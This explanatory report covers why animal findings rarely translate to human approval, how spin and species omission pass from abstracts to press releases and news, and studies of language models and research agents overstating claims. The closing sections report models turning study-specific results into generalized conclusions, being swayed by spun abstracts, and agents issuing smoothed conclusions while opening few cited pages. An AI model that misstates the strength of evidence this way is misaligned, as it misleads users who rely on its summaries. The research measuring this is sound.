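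Companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that, across 36 datasets, an average of 23.5% of clinical failures had non-biological causes, such as business strategy, while about 77% had biological causes, such as poor efficacy or toxicity. *From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory* puts the commercial share at only about 10%.

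Of every 100 treatments, 50 reach people and 5 win approval. Suppose 23.5% of the other 45 stopped for non-biological reasons and, generously, that all of these would otherwise have succeeded. About 11 more treatments would then have been approved, raising the rate from 5% to 16%. Commercial decisions could therefore account for a good part of the low approval rate, but most treatments would still fail.

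A treatment that fails for one disease can also win approval for another. Magee's example is Viagra, which developers first studied as a blood pressure drug. Such a drug helps patients, but its approval isn't evidence that the animal model of the first disease was predictive.

### Older and newer estimates

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications that compared animal and human results numerically. The reported rates of successful translation from animals to humans ranged from 0% to 100%, with no clear pattern by species or broad field. For the same five pancreatitis treatments, 81% of animal studies were positive but only 7.7% of human studies were. Treatments for alcohol abuse had positive results in 45 of 49 animal studies (92%) and 56 of 76 human studies (74%).

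Part of that range comes from mixing different measurements. Only 16 of the publications dealt with efficacy or translation in general, while 28 dealt with safety and 77 with how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs. Some reported the percentage of correct predictions, and others reported how closely animal and human values correlated. A figure of 50% can be no better than chance on the first measure but informative on the second. The choice of measure changes the answer even within one dataset. In a collection of drugs tested for cancer risk, rodent tests flagged 73% of the substances that cause cancer in humans, but only 20% of the substances they flagged cause cancer in humans.

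Leenaars and colleagues rated 81 of the 121 publications at high risk of funding bias, because a drug company, government regulator or animal rights organization had paid for the work or employed an author. These interests could bias the results in either direction. None of the publications mentioned a protocol posted in advance, and only 26% stated specific criteria for which studies they included. Leenaars and colleagues consider the data inconclusive and suitable only for generating hypotheses. An assistant can cite the review as evidence that rates vary, but it shouldn't average the rates or pick one from the middle.

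A more recent estimate, from September 2026, is lower than Ineichen's, partly because it defines success more strictly. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rodents and rabbits. One in five studies led to a human trial. Of 83 drugs that had reached trials with known outcomes, three (3.6%, 95% confidence interval 1.2% to 10.1%) were the first of their class to win approval for the tested injury.

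The team describes 3.6% as the success rate for novel preclinical therapies, but all 83 drugs had already reached human trials. The comparable figure from Ineichen and colleagues is 5 in 50, or 10%. The team's stricter definition of success may explain much of the gap, since counting older approvals, cell therapies and later members of an existing drug class raises its total to seven of 83, or about 8%. Multiplying the one-in-five figure by 3.6% would be a mistake because one in five is a share of studies and 3.6% is a share of drugs.

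Entwistle and colleagues also found that enthusiasm in the laboratory did not reliably predict results in patients. Half of the studies of progesterone for brain injury led to human trials, one of the highest shares in the review. Two large trials with about 2,000 patients in total then found no benefit.

A particular drug's own record would be more informative than any of these averages. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, 2026), 13 people in Switzerland who conduct, use or oversee animal research tried a dashboard that links animal studies to human trials of the same drug for the same disease. They valued AI help with finding and extracting evidence but were warier of letting it judge a study's quality. The dashboard lacked quantitative results, so it could show that a trial existed but not how large the benefit was.

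### The argument between critics and defenders

Critics of animal research see the low approval rate as a sign that the whole approach is mistaken. PETA's *Limited Predictive Value of Research Using Animals* argues that researchers usually do animal experiments poorly, and that even well-run experiments would not translate because species differ too much. Trunnell and Mand (2025), in *Response to "Humanity and Inhumanity of Nonhuman Primate Research"*, argue that animal research is no longer necessary and write that about 95% of new drugs fail in clinical testing. In Ineichen's data, 95% of treatments had not been approved, but half had never been tested in people. Among those that had, about 90% had not been approved. Filipova and colleagues, also critics, put clinical failure at 80% to 91% over six decades.

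Defenders reply that animal studies serve a narrower purpose. NABR, a US association that supports animal research, argues that whole animals remain essential for studying immune responses, long-term toxicity and effects across several organs, and that cell-based and computer methods complement them. Magee points out that 70% to 80% of research doesn't involve a live animal, so the failures reflect the whole development process. In comments reported by EARA, a European association that promotes animal research, the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge notes that many treatments are lost between larger human trials and approval, for reasons that may have little to do with the animal models.

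Magee also states that animal tests predict human safety 86% of the time, citing a 2017 drug industry analysis. According to Filipova and colleagues, this separate 86% figure is the analysis's negative predictive value, meaning that people showed no toxicity in 86% of the cases where animals showed none. When animals did show toxicity, people also did in only 43% of cases.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether better animal experiments would translate better. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* reports that there is no evidence yet that they would. Stroke researchers have worked hard to improve their animal studies, but this has not brought more treatments to patients, though the studies may still not be good enough. One older analysis in the Leenaars review found that a study's methods did not predict successful translation, but that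 a treatment was more likely to succeed if larger doses had produced larger effects in animals.

Sueur (2026) takes the critics' argument further in *The 5% Problem*. He argues that poor study quality can't explain most of the gap between species, because more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. That doesn't follow, because if weak methods exaggerated the earlier effects, a rigorous study's smaller estimate could better predict what happens in people. His other argument, that failures recur across unrelated diseases, is stronger, but either poor animal models or poor human trials could produce that pattern.

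Sueur accepts that approval also depends on funding, manufacturing and trial design. He sorted 86 works that cite the Ineichen study and found ten that defend animal research, none of them unconditionally, and twelve that criticize it. He sorted them alone and has published on one side of the debate, so the counts are only a rough guide.

The 5% figure can't settle this dispute because it has no comparison group. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices, whose developers make little use of animals. If similarly few devices reach approval, the low rate might reflect how hard it is to develop any treatment. An assistant can use the 5% figure to caution a reader about an early finding, but shouldn't present it as proof that animal research is worthless or that human trials are to blame.

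### How an effect gets lost between animals and people

Some differences are biological. Animals and humans process drugs differently, so scaling a dose by body weight may not give a patient the same exposure. One analysis in the Leenaars review found that internal doses in humans and mice differed 13-fold on average, compared with 1.6-fold for humans and dogs. Some newer drugs also act on targets that only humans have, so animal tests of their efficacy or toxicity have little relevance.

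Researchers also tend to reproduce only one part of a disease in animals. They often test stroke treatments in young, healthy animals, while most patients are older and have several other illnesses. A drug that protects a healthy animal's brain may do less for someone with diabetes and damaged arteries.

The timing of treatment can differ between animal and human studies even when the biology matches. In animal studies of cardiac arrest, researchers typically gave drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes in human studies. A drug that works only in the first ten minutes would therefore appear to work in animals but not in patients, even if the animal result was correct and the human trial was well run.

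Human trials can also miss a real benefit. Early trials for neurological diseases often have too few patients, and some dementia trials measure aspects of thinking that matter little to patients. Better decisions earlier in development may help. AstraZeneca reported that its success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it changed how it chose drug targets, selected patients and assessed safety. But as Filipova and colleagues point out, the company changed many things at once, including some of its laboratory models, so the increase doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from animal testing.

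### Alzheimer's mice

Researchers have created more than 210 rodent models of Alzheimer's disease. Mice that form plaques differ from patients in several ways, such as lacking tau tangles, and *Lost in translation* describes how attempts to fix these mismatches have often introduced new ones.

The first generation of Alzheimer's mice overproduce a protein called APP, which enzymes cut to produce amyloid-beta. People with Alzheimer's don't appear to overproduce APP. The extra APP also breaks into other fragments, any of which might contribute to the mice's memory problems. If the compound in the mouse paper worked by counteracting one of those fragments, it could help the mice without helping the user's parent.

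Many strains also carry a mutation in PSEN1, a gene for part of the enzyme that releases amyloid-beta. This mutation seems to disrupt brain cells even without amyloid. In some mice with both APP and PSEN1 mutations, the abnormalities disappeared when researchers removed only the PSEN1 mutation.

A second generation of mouse models avoids the overproduction by placing mutations in the mouse's own APP gene. But mice with a single mutation that causes inherited Alzheimer's in people had no plaques even at 22 months. Researchers got plaques only by combining several mutations that don't occur together in people. In one of these strains, the brain's energy use rises as plaques build up, unlike in patients.

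Mice that do develop tau tangles usually carry mutations linked to a different disease, frontotemporal dementia. Adult mice also naturally lack a whole group of the six forms of tau that people make. Combining tau and amyloid mutations produces a mouse that looks more like a patient, but almost no patient has that combination.

*Lost in translation* disputes the theory that amyloid drives Alzheimer's, and its interpretation of the PSEN1 results is part of that argument. The mismatches matter even if the theory is right. For example, companies developed drugs to reduce amyloid production by blocking the enzyme that releases it, but in trials the drugs worsened patients' cognition, probably because the enzyme has many other functions in the brain. An experiment that measures only amyloid would have missed this harm.

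One possible explanation for failed amyloid trials is that they treated patients too late. Two trials tested this by giving antibodies to people at high risk who had no symptoms, and neither succeeded. These results don't rule out a benefit from other drugs or from treatment at another stage, but they make late treatment less convincing as a complete explanation.

*From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory* puts the clinical failure rate of Alzheimer's drugs above 99%. If that is roughly right, the general 5% figure is too optimistic for the compound in the mouse paper, which hasn't reached a human trial. *The past, present, and future of Alzheimer's disease* calls the lack of animal models a major limiting factor and suggests that genetically modified primates may be better than rodents for studying the disease and its treatment.

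### An antibody that worked in both

Research on multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibers, includes both successes and failures. The antibody opicinumab showed promise in animals but missed its main goal in human trials. Another antibody, natalizumab, was highly effective in animal experiments and then in patients, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect. A virus that rodents don't have causes it, so testing more rodents would not have helped.

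## How papers, press releases and news drop the qualifications

Most people who hear about a mouse experiment never see the data, and anyone who summarizes the results along the way can drop a qualification. Researchers condense their results into an abstract and a title, a press officer rewrites these as a press release, and a journalist turns the release into a story, often under a headline someone else wrote.

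The results section of a mouse paper might state that treated mice found the platform ten seconds faster on average than untreated ones. The abstract might then conclude that the compound "improves memory in a model of Alzheimer's disease," the press release might announce a "potential new treatment for dementia," and the headline might be "Scientists reverse memory loss." Although each writer changed only a little, the headline describes a result nobody observed.

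Researchers have measured these changes in two ways. Studies of spin compare a paper's conclusions with its own data. Studies of press coverage compare press releases and news stories with the paper, so they don't count exaggerations that the paper already contained.

### Spin in abstracts

Spin is wording that makes a result look more favorable than the data show. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* includes unintentional spin in its definition, so people who code spin don't have to guess at motives.

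For a clinical trial, coders compare the abstract's conclusion with the result on the primary outcome, the main measurement for judging the treatment, and check any mismatch against a list. Suppose the mouse researchers had planned to judge the compound by how long mice took to find the platform. They found no significant difference overall, but treated females did better than untreated females. If the abstract concluded that "the compound improves memory," coders would record that the conclusion left out a null primary outcome and relied on a subgroup.

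*Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* describes a widely used list of 21 types of spin in abstracts, grouped into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. A scheme for coding news in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* explicitly counts applying animal results to humans as misleading extrapolation.

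Coding spin takes judgment, and trained coders often disagree. For *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012), two reviewers coded spin independently and then settled their differences. Their average kappa was 0.56, a little over halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

A study of 70 randomized trials in people, each with a press release, found spin in the abstract conclusions of 28 (40%). The most common type, in 14 abstracts, was failing to acknowledge that a primary outcome was not statistically significant. Spin appeared in 93% of press releases when the abstract had it, and in 17% when it did not. This suggests that press officers mostly passed on spin already in the abstract.

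Estimates of how often spin occurs vary widely between fields and types of study. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. The reported rates in trial abstracts ranged from 10% to 84%, with a median of 57%. Part of this variation comes from how researchers measured spin. Most wrote their own coding form, and fewer than half of those forms had gone through pilot or reliability testing.

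All the studies covered by these 35 reports involved human participants, so their rates can't be applied directly to mouse papers. One of the few checks on animal research found much less spin. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed* covers 48 studies of rodents with persistent pain, and the reviewers found spin in one abstract. That abstract concluded that burrowing was a suitable test for new painkillers, although some existing painkillers in the study had not restored burrowing. Finding spin in 1 of 48 is reassuring for that small field, but the rate for preclinical research as a whole is unknown.

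### Titles that leave out the mice

A title can mislead by omitting the species, even if it states nothing false about the data. In March 2019 James Heathers of Northwestern University started the Twitter account @justsaysinmice to call attention to headlines that did this. By January 2021 it had about 70,000 followers. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021) asked whether the omissions began with the scientists in *What’s not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*.

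Two researchers collected 623 open-access Alzheimer's papers from 2018 and 2019 that used mice. The titles of 405 mentioned mice or used a similar word, such as "murine" or "animal," and the other 218 (35%) did not. They then checked the headlines of news stories about each paper. Mice were mentioned in 46% of headlines when the paper's title mentioned them, but in only 10% when it did not.

Most of that gap came from Alzforum, a website that lists new papers by their full titles. The tracking service counted each listing as a news story, so a title that mentioned mice produced a headline that did too. After the pair removed copied titles, 20% of headlines mentioned mice when the paper's title did, and 14% when it did not. This difference was still statistically significant, but their test treated every headline as independent, even though the 70 headlines behind the 14% figure concerned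 only 18 papers. The evidence that journalists follow titles is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests, and most headlines that were not copies left out mice even when the title mentioned them.

Papers that omitted mice from their titles also got more attention. Those with any news coverage averaged 3.9 stories, compared with 3.0 for papers that mentioned mice, and the averages for tweets were 18.8 and 9.7. This doesn't show that the omission attracted the attention, because Triunfol and Gouveia did not examine the papers for other differences, and researchers may be more likely to leave mice out of a title when the finding seems important for people. Triunfol worked for Humane Society International, an animal protection group, but anyone can check the titles.

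The pair found little support for innocent explanations of the omission. Limits on title length were about equally common at journals that published papers with the species in the title and at journals that published papers without it. Only 8 of the 156 journals whose rules they checked required the species in the title, and 11 papers in those journals omitted it anyway. The pair proposed treating the omission as a new class of spin.

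*Reporting animal research* explains guidelines that ask authors to give the species, strain and sex in the abstract. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* (Migeon, 2014) examined more than 1,000 biology articles and found that many did not mention the species in either the title or the abstract. An AI assistant that reads only the abstract of such a paper may have no way to know that the subjects were mice.

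### From press release to news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the corresponding papers and any national news stories. Of these releases, 105 concerned animals, cells or computer simulations. Coders recorded whether the main statements were explicitly about something other than humans, implicitly about humans, or explicitly about humans. They counted a release as inflated if it was further along this scale toward humans than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion.

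By that standard, 36% of the releases were inflated. When a release was inflated, 86% of the related news stories were too, compared with 10% when it was not. Inflated stories were about nine times as common after an inflated release. The odds ratio is 56 because it compares odds of about 6 to 1 with odds of about 1 to 9. An assistant would exaggerate the difference if it reported this ratio as "56 times as likely".

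Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019).

| Studies of animals, cells or simulations | 2011 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 105 | 117 |
| Releases with inflated claims about humans | 36% | 21% |
| News stories inflated when the release was | 86% | 72% |
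| News stories inflated when the release was not | 10% | 9% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 56 (15 to 211) | 26.5 (6.1 to 116) |

The link between releases and news held up, but inflated releases became less common. Bratton and colleagues think an agreement on openness about animal research may be responsible. Researchers and press officers had told them that one reason for describing animal studies in human terms was to avoid drawing attention to animal facilities. Most of the universities signed the agreement from 2014 onward and promised to mention animals in relevant press releases. This explanation fits the much smaller fall in exaggerated claims about cause and effect, which the agreement didn't cover, though other changes between 2011 and 2014 could also have contributed.

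Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that inflated releases cause inflated news. The press officer and the journalist might independently make the same leap when a paper has obvious relevance to a common disease. Some journalists may also have worked from the journal's release instead of the university's. A causal link is still plausible, because journalists rely heavily on press releases and often reuse their quotes and facts. The size of the effect is much less certain. The confidence interval is so wide because only 19 of the inflated releases from 2011 led to any news.

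Scientists share responsibility for the releases. Sumner and colleagues note that press officers usually draft university releases with the researchers and don't issue them without the researchers' approval. The team also compared each release with its paper, without assuming the paper was right. If the mouse paper's discussion already called the compound a promising treatment for patients, a release that repeated the phrase would count as accurate.

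University press releases may exaggerate more often than those from journals. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found exaggerated causal claims in 33% of relevant releases from universities and 21% of those from leading journals. Only one journal release that exaggerated a non-human result received news coverage, so the team couldn't test whether news stories repeated such exaggerations.

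Caveats also seem to pass from press releases to news. Only about 15% of relevant releases in the combined university and journal data included a caveat about advice or causal claims, but the odds that a news story included such a caveat were nearly ten times higher when the release did. Journalists were not significantly less likely to cover releases with caveats, though this doesn't show whether caveats put readers off.

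### An experiment with real press releases

To find out whether better releases would improve the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomized trial with nine UK press offices at journals, universities and funders. The offices sent the team draft releases about health research, and 312 entered the analysis. The team randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

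- In the claim group (64 releases), the team suggested wording that matched the evidence. A correlation between wine and cancer could become "drinking wine may increase cancer risk," while an experiment could support "increases."
- In the statement group (79), it suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect.
- In the combined group (80), it suggested both changes.
- In the control group (89), it suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage."

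Press officers could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The team then collected 2,257 news stories and coded them without knowing which group each release was in.

Comparing the groups as assigned keeps the benefit of randomization. In this comparison, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the team had tried to correct the release's claims, compared with 52% when it had not. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it came mainly from the group that received both changes. The main claims in the stories matched the evidence 62% of the time when the team had tried to correct the release and 60% when it had not. Statements about causality appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

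The trial had little chance of finding a large effect on the news, even if every journalist had copied the release, because the groups' final releases were so similar. Many press officers had already written cautious drafts, and they rejected some of the suggestions. Among releases on observational studies, 76% of headlines were cautious in the groups that received claim suggestions, compared with 70% in the other groups.

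The team also compared releases by what they contained when issued, regardless of assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it did not. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in fewer than 1% otherwise. These differences are much larger, but this comparison is not randomized, so press officers who choose careful wording may work on different subjects or deal with different journalists.

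News coverage didn't fall significantly in any of these comparisons. This is the most useful result for press officers who worry that caution will reduce publicity, though the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The trial also tested only claims about cause and effect. Adams and colleagues expect other kinds of caution to carry over from press releases to news too, but they did not test whether adding "in mice" to a release would lead headlines to mention mice.

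### The rewards for promotional language

Scientists have reasons to make their work sound important. According to *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*, competition for funding encourages exaggerated promises about stem cell research. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* adds that funders often encourage, and sometimes require, applicants to use grand, positive language.

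Promotional language is associated with more citations and funding. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, counted words such as "unprecedented" and "promising" in more than 130,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. The average abstract had about one and a half such words. Having roughly two more was associated with 9% more citations a year and 5% more online mentions, after adjusting for factors such as journal, year and subject. The team also cites an analysis of more than 11,500 biomedical grant applications, in which those with more promotional language were more likely to win funding. These figures don't show that the language caused the success, because better research might lead to both stronger wording and more citations and funding.

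The press release studies seem to contradict this, because exaggerated releases did not attract significantly more news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 50% of releases with inflated claims about humans received coverage, compared with 43% of the others. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points lower to 27 points higher, so the study could easily have missed a small increase in coverage. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

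Promotional language is also becoming more common. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analyzed 17 million abstracts from 2000 to 2024 and found increases in all 23 fields, accelerating markedly from 2023. They also scored abstracts on their use of 300 words that are unusually common in AI-written text, such as "delve." In medicine and three other fields, the quarter of abstracts with the most AI-associated words had about 30% more promotional language than the quarter with the fewest.

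AI writing tools may be adding hype, but this comparison can't prove it. The AI-associated words include "groundbreaking," which sounds promotional whoever writes it, so the AI and promotional scores may partly measure the same thing. The promotional list also includes words with ordinary scientific uses, such as "significant" and "effective."

Counting promotional words can't identify an overclaim. "A novel compound improved memory in 5xFAD mice" may be accurate even though "novel" is promotional. "The compound improves memory in Alzheimer's disease" contains no promotional words, but it is unsupported if the compound has been tested only in mice. *Hype or not?* (2025) is about automatically detecting promotional language in biomedical research. Detection tools could help editors tone down their journals' prose, but someone would still have to compare each claim with the data.

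### Faithful summaries of inflated sources

An AI summary can match its source exactly and still pass on the author's overclaim. If an assistant had accurately restated the abstract conclusions of the 70 trials that Yavchitz and colleagues studied, 40% of its summaries would have contained spin. If it had restated the press releases instead, 47% would have. These figures don't include any exaggeration the assistant might add.

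The full paper is a better source because it contains the results that the abstract should reflect. Assessors in the same study judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials when they read the full articles, and in 79% when they read only the press releases. But an assistant gains very little from reading the whole paper if it then repeats the concluding paragraph. It has to compare the conclusion with the methods and results, including the species, the number of animals and whether the main planned measurement changed. In the mouse paper, those sections would support "ten treated mice found a platform about ten seconds faster," whatever the title claimed.

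Repeated coverage can also make a claim look better supported than it is. When a press release about a non-human study in the 2011 sample made the news, it led to two or three stories on average. If a research agent finds the same claim in a paper, its press release and three news stories, all five report one experiment, so the agent shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation.

An assistant that discounted every source by a fixed amount would understate findings that had been reported accurately. Most of the university releases about non-human studies claimed no more than the paper did, and Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that some papers may be too cautious.

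## How language models change the strength of scientific claims

Language models, the systems that generate an assistant's text, can add exaggeration to any already in their sources. Researchers have compared models' summaries of single papers with the originals, and the conclusions of long AI-written reports with the sources they cite. The researchers found overstatement in both summaries and reports, but some models overstated far more often than others.

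### Summaries of a single paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were summaries of full clinical articles. Coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in each original and each summary:

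- Generic statements, such as "the compound improves memory."
- Present-tense claims turn what happened in one study ("improved") into something that holds now ("improves").
- Action-guiding claims recommend something, as in "doctors should consider the compound."

A text with any of these counted as generalized. Peters and Chin-Yee calculated a model's overall rate by subtracting the percentage of original texts that were generalized from the percentage of its summaries that were. For example, 20% of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. When they simply asked LLaMA 3.3 70B to summarize those abstracts, 89% of its summaries had generalized conclusions, a difference of 69 percentage points.

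The table gives this difference for the six models that summarized the medical abstracts under all three prompts. The prompts were a plain request, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
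| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The rates for ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek range from 26% to 73%. In every model except Claude, the request for accuracy produced the highest rate. Across all abstract summaries, this request roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

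One of LLaMA 3.3's summaries was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. The summary called the drug an effective and safe option for controlling blood sugar in that group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the finding about body mass index.

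Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). As with the press releases, the odds ratio makes the difference look larger than it is. If 30% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many. Peters and Chin-Yee note that these experts may be more careful than press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are worse than the people who usually write about science for the public.

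### What the coding counts and what it misses

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises readers not to take its conclusions at face value, and first examines its definition of overgeneralization. The definition depends heavily on grammar. "The compound improves memory in 5xFAD mice" counts as generalized because it is an unquantified claim in the present tense, even though it names the exact strain. "The compound improved memory" doesn't mention the mice, but under the study's definitions it would apparently count as restricted because it is in the past tense. A model could therefore do well on this test and still omit the species every time.

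Even a change of tense can matter. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective," which also drops the reference to the study. How much such a change misleads depends on the reader, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) is about how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements differently. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a broad conclusion is sometimes justified. They assessed only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence supported each claim.

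That standard works poorly when the source is already broad. The pair's totals imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, the group that would include a mouse paper in *Nature*, had generalized conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo added a net 30 generalized conclusions to the medical set and only 3 to the science set, which had little room for more.

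The pair tested ten models, the last in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them, so the rates shouldn't be quoted as the error rates of current assistants. Newer models in the study tended to overgeneralize more, but there were exceptions. Summaries from the Claude versions tested did not differ significantly from the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 had less than half the rate of ChatGPT-4o. The medical texts were also mostly about people, and the pair didn't choose any of the texts to test whether models turn claims about mice into claims about patients.

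The experiment still shows that a model can omit a qualification that appears in the text it is given. The abstracts were short and the models received them in full, so missing information can't explain the errors.

### Whether spin in an abstract influences a model

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the source itself is misleading. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose wording favored the treatment even though no primary outcome was statistically significant. For an earlier experiment on doctors and researchers, another team had rewritten each abstract without this spin, at nearly the same length, and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A." Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10, based on each version, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

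The human experts in the earlier experiment rated the benefit 0.71 points higher when they read the version with spin. The models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and all 22 shifted more than the experts did.

One of the trials tested whether adding a second method to a standard cervical examination would find more precancerous changes. The spun abstract emphasized women with mildly abnormal test results, for whom the combination found changes in 14.4% and the standard examination in 11.4%. The rewritten abstract gave the result for all the women, 21.8% versus 19.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the spun abstract and 3 for the rewritten one.

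Some of this shift may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts restored results that the originals had left out, giving anyone who read only the abstract different evidence. But the experts read the same pairs and shifted much less.

Most of the models could recognize spin to some degree when asked directly. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. Even the models that scored above 80% shifted their benefit ratings more than the experts did. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Giving them the correct label instead reduced it to 1.94.

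The team also had each model rewrite the abstracts in plain language at a fifth-grade reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from these rewrites alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, so the rewrites had kept the spin. The team couldn't tell whether rewriting made the spin stronger, and no lay readers took part in the rating.

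A second set of 150 abstracts, from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, gave weaker results. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and the average gap was 1.99 points. Asking models to look for spin first still helped, but less than with the cancer abstracts. Giving each model its own earlier answer on whether the abstract contained spin didn't help. The 22 models are also old now, and all the abstracts described trials in people. Still, it takes very little effort to ask an assistant whether an abstract's conclusion matches its results before asking whether the treatment works.

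### How SmoothScore checks a research agent's conclusions

Research agents have more ways to overstate a claim because they have to combine sources that may disagree. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, describe a failure they call smoothing. A conclusion is smoothed if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole justifies only a weaker or narrower one. Checking citations one at a time can miss this, because each source may support part of the conclusion.

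Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models to assess a report in five steps. Suppose an agent has written a report on the memory compound.

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and conditions. One might be "the compound reliably improves memory in Alzheimer's mice."
2. Two agents go through the full text of every cited document. The first collects evidence for the conclusion, such as the faster swimming times. The second looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it, such as an experiment in older mice that found no benefit.
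3. A model identifies the topics in the documents that bear on the conclusion, such as the animals' age or the choice of memory test, and merges duplicates.
4. A model sorts the evidence by topic, which puts the results from younger and older mice side by side.
5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to how much it would have to change to match the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and 2 means it needs an added caveat. A 3 means an important qualification is missing, but the central point is defensible once it is added. A 4 means the conclusion needs to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means it needs replacing. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or more as severe. The conclusion about the mice would probably score a 3 or a 4 because of the word "reliably", depending on how strong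 the negative experiment was.

The team tested seven systems on four sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 all had web search. Gemini Deep Research is Google's dedicated research agent, and DR Tulu and QUEST are open systems that anyone can run. The table shows results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Materially overstated conclusions | Severely overstated conclusions | Cited pages opened |
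|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | unknown |

On the other three sets, Sol and Luna again had the lowest rates of material overstatement. Gemini had the highest, at 85% to 92%. Most of these overstatements scored 3, so the agent had usually left out an important qualification rather than reached the wrong conclusion.

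Gemini's reports were also the longest and cited the most documents. But among reports by the same system, the number of cited documents was almost unrelated to the scores, and longer reports scored only slightly worse. Asking an agent for a shorter report would therefore probably not help much.

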